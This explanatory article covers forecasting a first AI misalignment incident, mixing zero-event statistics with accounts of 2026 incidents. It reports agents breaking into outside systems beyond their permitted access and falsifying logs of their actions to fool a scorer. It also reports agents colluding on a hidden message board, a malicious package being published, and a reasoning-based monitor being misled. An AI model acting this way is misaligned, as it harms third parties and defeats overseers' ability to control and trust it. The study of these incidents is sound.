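# Estimating When a First AI Misalignment Incident Will Happen, With No Earlier Events to Count

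## What does it take to put a date on something that has never happened?

Forecasting a first AI misalignment incident means estimating the probability that, by a given date, an AI system will cause harm through its own actions and against what its developers or users intended. Forecasters face the same problem with other unprecedented events, such as an airline's first fatal crash or the first severe reaction to a new drug. Statisticians and reliability engineers worked on such cases long before anyone applied their methods to AI.

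Most estimates of risk start from a count of past events. According to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, reliability theory developed among nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable premiums. These insurers could count wrecks and deaths. Whether an AI forecaster has anything to count depends on the severity threshold, the least harm an event must cause to qualify. This could be as low as unauthorised access to someone's computers, or higher, such as a death or a billion dollars of damage. Some kinds of incident have already occurred, such as those disclosed by the AI company Anthropic and reported in ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), but the count is zero at any threshold that no event has yet reached.

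### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls an AI system misaligned when it has a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. The report describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may train the system towards a goal that only approximates the one they intended. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

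*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as harm that a user deliberately instructs the system to cause, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. An ordinary malfunction, which the paper calls a mistake, involves no ill intent on any side. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line and causes an outage because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

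They define misalignment as harm that the system causes "knowingly", in a broad sense of the word. A behaviour qualifies if the reason for it lies inside the system or its training process, whether or not the system can state that reason. If an assistant jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies in the surroundings. But an assistant that agrees with whatever its users believe, because human raters rewarded agreement during training, is misaligned.

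Misalignment overlaps with other categories of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, and Shah and colleagues accept that a single event can fall into more than one of their categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A forecaster still has to decide which events count. A blackout that a hacker causes with an AI tool is not a misalignment incident, however bad the blackout, and its probability depends on different things, such as how many hackers there are.

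### Why the answer is not zero

The simplest estimate of an event's rate divides the number of times it has happened by the exposure, which is the number of opportunities it has had to happen. For an AI system, the exposure might be ten million conversations. One incident in those conversations would suggest a per-use rate (the chance of an incident per unit of exposure) of one in ten million. With no incidents, the estimate is zero whether there have been ten conversations or ten billion, though hardly anyone would conclude from this that an incident is impossible.

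Winkler, Smith and Fryback work through a medical version of this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long given patients a contrast agent that makes scans clearer but causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had such a reaction. The rate that best fits these data is zero. But if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the report is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

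The same dispute has reached AI regulation. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) contrast a frequentist, who may argue that an event absent from the data has probability zero, with a Bayesian, who starts from a prior and so arrives at a probability above zero. They also point out that if regulators accepted the frequentist's zero, a company could lower its measured risk by collecting less data, since it would then record fewer harms. That incentive is itself a good reason to distrust an estimate of zero.

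A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns to the possible rates before taking the record into account. Winkler and colleagues centre theirs on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assign a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Combining this prior with the 167 uneventful cases gives a 0.022% chance that the next patient reacts. This is a predictive probability, meaning the chance of at least one event in a stated amount of future exposure (here, one patient), averaged over the remaining uncertainty about the rate. A different prior would have produced a different number.

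### From a rate to a date

To convert a per-use rate into a rate over time, a forecaster multiplies it by deployment volume, the amount of use per unit of time. The result is a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the first event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With invented numbers, a per-use rate of one in a hundred billion and a volume of five billion uses a year give a hazard rate of 5% a year. NIST compares a hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant and may show a different speed the next.

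The same risk can seem negligible when stated per interaction and serious when stated per year. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a given interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of doing harm, but the chance that some interaction does harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over people and over time. In the invented example, one in a hundred billion per interaction and five per cent a year describe the same system.

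Getting from a hazard to a date takes one more step. Cut the future into short slices. The chance of getting through a slice without the event is one minus the hazard for that slice, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these numbers. As the slices become very short, the product approaches exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up from now until time T and exp(−H) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. The chance that the event has happened by time T is whatever remains:

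P(event by T) = 1 − exp(−H)

If the hazard is a steady 5% a year, the cumulative hazard H over ten years is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the chance that the event happens within the decade is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. Adding 5% ten times would give 50%, which is too high because the hazard in year eight matters only if the first seven years passed without the event. For a steady hazard, NIST's *Exponential* gives the median wait as 0.693 divided by the rate, which here is about 14 years. By then, the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mean wait is one divided by the rate, or 20 years. It is longer than the median because a few very long waits pull the average up.

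People have long confused an event's rate with its probability. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA note by Adams, illustrates the difference with land in a "100-year floodplain", where floods arrive at an average rate of one a century. The chance of at least one flood is 9.5% in any ten-year period and about 63% over a full century, so the label doesn't mean that exactly one flood will happen every hundred years.

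The formula also works when the hazard changes over time. NIST's engineers approximate a changing hazard by treating it as constant within each week or month, then adding up the hazards for those periods. If the hazard were 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, H would be 0.07 and the chance of an incident within three years would be about 6.8%.

### Ever, by a date, and most likely when

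Whether the event will ever happen depends on H, the cumulative hazard, over all future time. If the hazard stays constant, however small, H grows without limit and the probability of the event approaches 1. At one in a million per year, the event is still certain in the long run, but the median wait is about 693,000 years, which is too long to matter for planning. If the hazard falls over time, H can stay finite. For example, if the hazard starts at 5% a year and shrinks continuously at a rate of 10% a year, H never exceeds 0.5 and the event has only a 39% chance of ever happening. Calling an incident inevitable is therefore a claim about the hazard in the distant future, which cannot be settled from today's hazard alone.

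Asking whether the event will happen by a given date is easier to answer than asking when it will happen, because it requires estimating the hazard rate only up to that date. It is also the question that an insurer or a regulator can act on, and the answer will be known once the date passes.

The most likely year for a first event can be far from the median and the mean. Under a steady hazard of 5% a year, the most likely year is the coming one, with a chance of 4.9%, against 4.6% for the year after and 3.1% for the tenth. Later years are less likely only because the event may already have happened by then. Even so, there is a 95% chance that the coming year passes without it. A forecaster with this view could truthfully answer "next year", "in 14 years" or "in 20 years", when asked for the most likely year, the median or the mean respectively. If the hazard rises steeply enough, the most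 likely year comes later, but the three answers may still differ. A headline that gives a single year for the first AI disaster is therefore hard to interpret unless its author explains which of the three it is.

### Chance, and not knowing the rate

The worked case assumed that everybody knows the hazard is 5%, so the only uncertainty left was chance, as with a fair die. In practice the hazard itself is also uncertain. The usual technical names for these two kinds of uncertainty, which Gasiola and colleagues also use, are aleatoric for chance and epistemic for lack of knowledge.

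A small example shows why a forecaster should keep them separate. Suppose the forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% or 9.5% a year. The average is still 5%, but the ten-year chance is about 5% at the lower hazard and 61% at the higher one. Those chances average to 33%, noticeably less than the 39% for a steady 5% hazard.

The larger difference appears after ten years without an event. A forecaster who knew the hazard was 5% a year would still put it at 5% in year eleven. For a forecaster who was unsure, the quiet decade is evidence for the lower hazard, whose probability rises from 50% to 71%, and the average hazard drops from 5% to about 3.1%. An uneventful record is therefore informative only to someone who was unsure of the rate, as everyone should be about AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control, a severe outcome that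 misalignment makes more likely, as "unusually ambiguous".

The standard test of such forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 40% of the days for which the forecast was 40%. The event must be defined carefully. Gasiola and colleagues observe that "40 percent" could instead mean rain for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is nearly certain. A first incident happens only once, and a 39% forecast is compatible with it happening or not happening, so checking calibration requires many forecasts, on many questions, from the same person or method.

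### Where information comes from when the count is zero

Reliability engineers face a similar problem, which NIST calls the paradox of reliability analysis. A good product seldom fails, so engineers who test it see few of the failures they need to measure its reliability. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures, so a test of ten units in which five fail is more informative than a test of a thousand in which two fail. With no failures, the estimate has to rely heavily on other information.

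A long record without an incident still makes high incident rates implausible, and the rule of three, a standard shortcut, converts the record's length into an upper bound on the rate. The record doesn't settle where below that bound the rate lies, so the estimate also depends on prior assumptions. Growth in use matters too, because future use may far exceed all use so far, and a per-use rate that was too low to notice last year may become noticeable.

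Tests and near misses can reveal failures before they do damage. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of outcome that have not yet appeared in a sample. It focuses on the mix of uses that a system will meet after release, whereas software testers usually try to cover all possible inputs evenly. Hardware engineers often strain parts far beyond normal use until some fail, but they then need a model to infer from those failures how parts would fail under ordinary conditions.

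Forecasters can use incident rates, or at least lessons, from other technologies. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to use, and argues that rough, contested probabilities from experts are unavoidable when a decision cannot wait. The remaining option is forecasters' own judgement, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends where data are sparse. As precautions, it recommends formal procedures for questioning the experts, training in calibration, and panels diverse enough for individual biases to average out.

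## What counts as the first incident, and has it already happened?

Some kinds of AI misalignment incident happened for the first time in 2026. Whether a particular event counts as the first depends on how much harm it did, whom it harmed and why the system acted as it did. Nobody can say whether the investor Rob Toews was right to predict that the first real AI safety incident would happen in 2025 without settling these points.

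### Four severity thresholds

The lowest threshold is unwanted behaviour in a test that affects nobody outside the developer's laboratory. AI systems crossed it long ago. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites a boat-racing program from about a decade earlier that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

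An unauthorised effect on an outsider's real systems is more serious. For example, an AI agent might break into the servers of a company that has no part in the test. (An agent is an AI model with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, rather than only answer questions.) The damage may be slight, and the company may never notice it.

A death or a very large loss is far above that on the scale. One death and a billion dollars of damage are so different that a forecaster should estimate each separately. A lasting loss of control, in which an AI system keeps acting against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, is at the top. The word "lasting" is needed because OpenAI has already lost control of some agents for several days before shutting them down.

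A small break-in can be a precursor to a disastrous one, meaning a more common event that could lead to it. It should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate for the disaster. But it leaves the count of disasters at zero, and counting it as a disaster confuses the rate of small break-ins with the rate of disastrous ones.

### What the official definitions would count

The broadest official definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, including psychological health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the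 environment. They count an organisation's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. They call an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not an AI hazard, which includes near misses.

They add two narrower terms. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, or similarly grave damage of the other kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

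These definitions leave out the cause of an incident, which is a drawback for forecasting misalignment. Perset and Aranda explicitly include intentional misuse, so a fraud that someone commits with an AI tool counts as an incident, as does an agent disobeying its owner. Many AI incidents in the OECD's sense had happened before 2026, but we can learn very little about misalignment from their number alone.

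Under the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Freshfields explains, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report such incidents under two articles. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on it. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

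California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, comes closest to describing misalignment, but it also sets the highest bar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. Most qualifying events involve physical injury or enormous damage. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

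Deception is the one case in which SB 53 requires no actual harm. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

If an agent wiped a small company's customer records, the OECD would therefore count it as an incident. The EU would count it as a serious incident only if the harm to property was serious enough, and California would not require anyone to report it.

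### Three disputed cases in February and March

In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) argued at the end of March that the debate over whether AI systems could turn on people was over. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who founded a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, based this on three recent cases and said they formed a pattern because they had happened within three weeks.

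In one case, an AI agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected code it submitted to his project. The harm fell on an outsider, and Perset and Aranda would count damage to a person's reputation as harm. However, Krueger does not discuss whether the agent's owner had encouraged the attack. If the owner did, the case belongs under misuse.

In another, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, who had told it not to act without her approval. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it kept running despite repeated attempts to stop it remotely, and she had to intervene physically. A related entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), classes deletions of this kind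 as an incident because users actually lost data, and attributes them to a malfunction. Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake if the agent lost track of Yue's instruction during a long job, but misalignment if its training had taught it to put finishing the job above obeying her. Whether the cause was misalignment is harder to establish, because Yue would have seen the same behavior in either case.

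The remaining case involved ROME, an agent that researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were still training. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) describes how it mined cryptocurrency with the researchers' computing power, opened hidden network connections and set off security alarms. Of the three cases, this looks most like misalignment. Unless a person with access to the machines was responsible, something in the agent or its training must have caused the mining. But Krueger complains that the developers gave no clear explanation and that no law obliged them to let anyone else investigate.

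The evidence for the supposed pattern is weaker than the evidence for the individual cases. Krueger places the email deletions two weeks before the article, but the OECD's entry on them is dated 23 February, more than a month before the article. The date when a training mishap is reported is a poor guide to when it occurred. The OECD's ROME entry also has a note explaining why the event qualifies that refers to an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, so anyone estimating a rate from such a monitor would have to read the entries first.

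### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack, according to the programmer Willison. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet.

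OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists what the agents did between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

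OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research examine the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Because the agents were recruiting and helping one another, the attack should count as one incident, not 700, when estimating a rate.

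OpenAI could have noticed sooner. On 13 May an agent in training used a stranger's Hugging Face credential, left exposed on the internet, to look for a file. On 26 May other agents used more such credentials to create a repository and a small application on the site. These events were minor, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting them with the July attack, but they were already unauthorised effects on an outsider's systems. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

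On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. A week later the agents' activity took the service down completely. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post OpenAI published the same day uses "should" instead of "could".

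The June alert complicates the idea of detection probability, the chance that someone notices and records an incident that happens. The tool flagged the activity and people reviewed it, but they did not recognise that it had to stop. The Decoder points out that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the hack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

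Even so, a senior official from California's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law covers cyberattacks carried out without human oversight only if they do far more harm than this one did. Its clause on deception may not apply either. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries. But in the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer and did not mention fooling people.

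The attack may have fallen outside the EU's rules for a different reason. Article 55 applies once a company has put a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. That reason applies to only part of the attack, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 to the public.

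In Congress, two representatives cited the attack on 23 July when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it either. Under the draft that *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes, companies would have to report ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a few other events such as a loss of control, but only if these happened outside "structured testing". ExploitGym was structured testing, so a forecaster who relied only on mandatory reports could have kept recording zero incidents.

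### How Anthropic found incidents it had missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes the results. The company's staff started on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April.

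In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so that it was available. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped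 once it concluded that the target was real.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. One of the three was in the security business. A forecaster therefore can't count on affected companies to report incidents of this kind.

The search had also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it was in another set of runs with internet access, which staff came across in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

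Someone estimating the chance of a first break-in at the start of July 2026 would thus have counted no earlier cases. But Anthropic's models had already carried out at least two break-ins, in January and April, and OpenAI's agents had used strangers' accounts in May. As the companies kept looking, the date of the first known case moved from July to April and then to January, and it may move again.

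The larger scan makes that less likely, at least for severe cases at Anthropic. It found all four known incidents, though its designers already knew what those looked like. Using Claude as the reviewer also has a weakness. A new monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the whole environment was simulated. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

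The rate also depends heavily on the choice of exposure. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in about 120 million. The larger total includes huge numbers of runs in which Claude probably could not reach the internet, so the first rate is the better guide to what happens when such a test goes wrong. To use it for anything else, a forecaster would also need to know how often tests go wrong in this way.

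On 6 August Meta also confirmed that one of its models had behaved similarly during a test, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The contractor, Irregular, had accidentally left internet access open. Irregular also ran the tests that produced all four of Anthropic's incidents, so these five cases may reflect one contractor's error repeated five times. They are much weaker evidence of a high rate than five unrelated break-ins would be.

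The UK AI Security Institute has reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the EU about agents that took over a German wiki. The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the takeover may be only a hazard under the OECD's definitions. It still counts as an unauthorised effect on an outsider on the scale used here.

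### Operational failure or misalignment?

When Anthropic first disclosed its incidents, it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to tools and runs it on a task.) There was a good case for this. Claude had been told in its prompt that everything was simulated, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look. Its task was to break into a computer, and tests like these often include realistic details, so such details didn't prove that the target was real. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. If the contractor had blocked internet access as planned, none of the incidents would have happened.

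Anthropic later changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its new assessment, which covers the first three incidents in depth and the January one only in a preliminary way, found two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

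Most of the evidence concerns Mythos 5. During the incident it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking at about the same rate and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The information was therefore sufficient, and the model's own course of action seems to have distorted its interpretation.

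The other two models' cases are less clear-cut. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its behaviour is closer to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, although the model made almost no effort to check its assumption. The research model's decision to stop had seemed the most encouraging part of the July disclosure, but the model carried on in most of the reruns.

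Anthropic still considers the incidents limited in severity. Each involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned task, and the company found no sign of goals beyond that task or of attempts to evade oversight. These are good reasons not to compare the incidents with an AI system pursuing plans of its own. But they don't rule out misalignment, because a model that pursues its task even when doing so harms a stranger fits Bengio and colleagues' description of a model trained towards an approximate goal.

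The case for misalignment is stronger at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though they realised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some even put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. This fits less well with the view of a Hugging Face employee, quoted in Fortune (2026), who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was just working on its task. The agents probably bore Hugging Face no malice, but none of the definitions requires it. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, so part of the cause lies in the training process, which points to misalignment rather than a mistake. OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned, and the whole episode a "warning shot".

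The missing safeguards matter more for estimating the rate of incidents than for deciding what counts as one. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An incident rate per hour of testing without safeguards therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use, or vice versa. But this exposure will continue, because companies need to test their strongest models without safeguards to learn what the models can do.

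### What was still at zero in December 2026

None of the 2026 disclosures described above involved a death or a loss anywhere near a billion dollars. But whether a misaligned AI system has ever contributed to a death is disputed because of lawsuits like the one in the OECD's ROME entry, which concerns a chatbot's influence on a person with delusions. Such a death would count only if the chatbot's behaviour contributed to it and came from misalignment, such as a trained habit of agreeing with users. Both points would need proof beyond the allegations in a lawsuit.

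There was also no case of lasting loss of control. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the model family chiefly responsible. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of such a loss of control from the most capable internal models at four leading AI companies. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it concluded that AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but could not make them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. The companies have since built more capable models, so this finding may be out of date.

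| Severity threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour in a test | Passed | Reward hacking, known for about a decade |
| Unauthorised effects on the developer's own systems | Passed | OpenAI's research systems, June and July 2026; possibly ROME earlier |
| Unauthorised effects on outsiders' systems, during training or testing | Passed | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026; earliest known break-in by an Anthropic model, January 2026 |
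| Harm to users or outsiders from an agent in ordinary use | Disputed | Yue's deleted emails and the article attacking a software engineer; the cause is unclear in both |
| A death | Disputed | A lawsuit over a chatbot's influence; neither causation nor misalignment is established |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Still at zero | No known case |
| Lasting loss of control | Still at zero | OpenAI shut its agents down within days of the alert on 19 July |

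## How much does a record of zero events rule out?

The count of the most severe kinds of AI misalignment incident was still zero in December 2026. This is evidence against high incident rates, because a high rate would probably have produced an incident by now. The more exposure the record covers, the lower the rates it can rule out. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of an event per trial at about 3/n after zero events in n independent trials.

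### Where the three comes from

Suppose an AI system has a per-use rate of p. The chance that one use passes without an incident is 1 − p, and if the uses are independent, the chance that all n of them do is (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is −2.996, and for small p the quantity ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

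p ≈ 3/n

A blog post called *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* applies this to proofreading. If the first 20 pages of a book contain no typos, the chance that a page has one is below 3/20, or 15%. The exact bound is 14%, so the shortcut is fairly accurate even for a sample this small. After 200 clean pages, the bound falls to 1.5%.

Some exposure is measured in running time rather than separate trials. If incidents arrive at a rate of λ per hour, the Poisson version of the same calculation gives a chance of exp(−λT) that none occur in T hours. Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T. If a fleet of agents has run for a million hours without an incident, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is therefore about three per million hours.

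The bound applies per unit counted in the record. Two hundred clean pages and two hundred clean sentences both give 1.5%, but per page in one case and per sentence in the other. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's later assessment, so a rate per run of that kind is not comparable with a rate per chat message.

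The choice of 95% is mathematically arbitrary. For any other confidence level, the multiplier is ln(1/p), where p is the chance of a clean record that the forecaster is willing to tolerate.

| Confidence level | Chance of a clean record if the rate is at the bound | Upper bound after n clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69/n |
| 80% | 20% | 1.61/n |
| 90% | 10% | 2.30/n |
| 95% | 5% | 3.00/n |
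| 99% | 1% | 4.61/n |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 6.91/n |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the upper bound by only about half. Statistical software sometimes gives 3.7/n for a 95% interval because it reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit, even though the lower limit is zero when there are no events.

### Surgeons with perfect records

The rule became widely known through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their example was the contrast agent with no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the risk of a serious reaction, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The new agent could therefore have been much more dangerous than the old one, even with no serious reactions in the first report.

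Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues brought the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths in the new field of keyhole surgery. The paper collected published series of gallbladder and appendix operations, none of which included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, which correspond to series of about 750 and 25 patients. One paper had called keyhole removal of the appendix "the method of choice". Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rested on single studies.

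They also warned that a high bound from a small series does not mean the operation is more dangerous there. The bound depends only on the number of patients. An AI developer with 10,000 clean test runs has a bound a thousand times as high as one with 10 million, so a regulator who ranked the two by their bounds would be ranking them by how many tests they had run.

Showing that a rate is very low takes an enormous record. Take the invented system from earlier, with a per-use rate of one in a hundred billion and five billion uses a year. To get the 95% bound down to that rate, its developer would need 300 billion uses without an incident, which would take 60 years. The attempt would probably fail, because that many uses would produce three incidents on average, and the chance of having none is 5%. A developer can expect to pass such a test only if the true rate is far below the bound it wants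 to establish.

### What 95% confidence means

A 95% confidence level means that if people computed bounds this way for many systems, at least about 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rates. Decision Science News, a blog on the psychology of decisions, illustrated this with a simulation and quoted a statistician who complained that the interval is sometimes very broad.

After a particular clean record, the chance that the rate is below 3/n can be far lower than 95%. Suppose a regulator tests a large number of AI systems for n uses each. Unknown to the regulator, 99% of them have a rate of 4/n, which is above the bound, and 1% have a rate of 0.1/n. A system of the worse kind has only a 1.8% chance of a clean test, against 90% for the better kind. But the worse kind is so common that it accounts for about two thirds of the clean records, and in those cases the true rate is higher than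 the regulator's bound of 3/n. The method still has its 95% success rate, because that figure also covers the many tests in which incidents occurred.

To say how likely the rate is to fall in a given range, the regulator would need a prior, which is a known or assumed distribution of rates before testing began. A forecaster who starts out considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely will be about 95% sure, after n uses without an event, that the rate is below 3/n. Few people would hold that prior for AI disasters, since it implies a 50% chance that more than half of all uses end in one.

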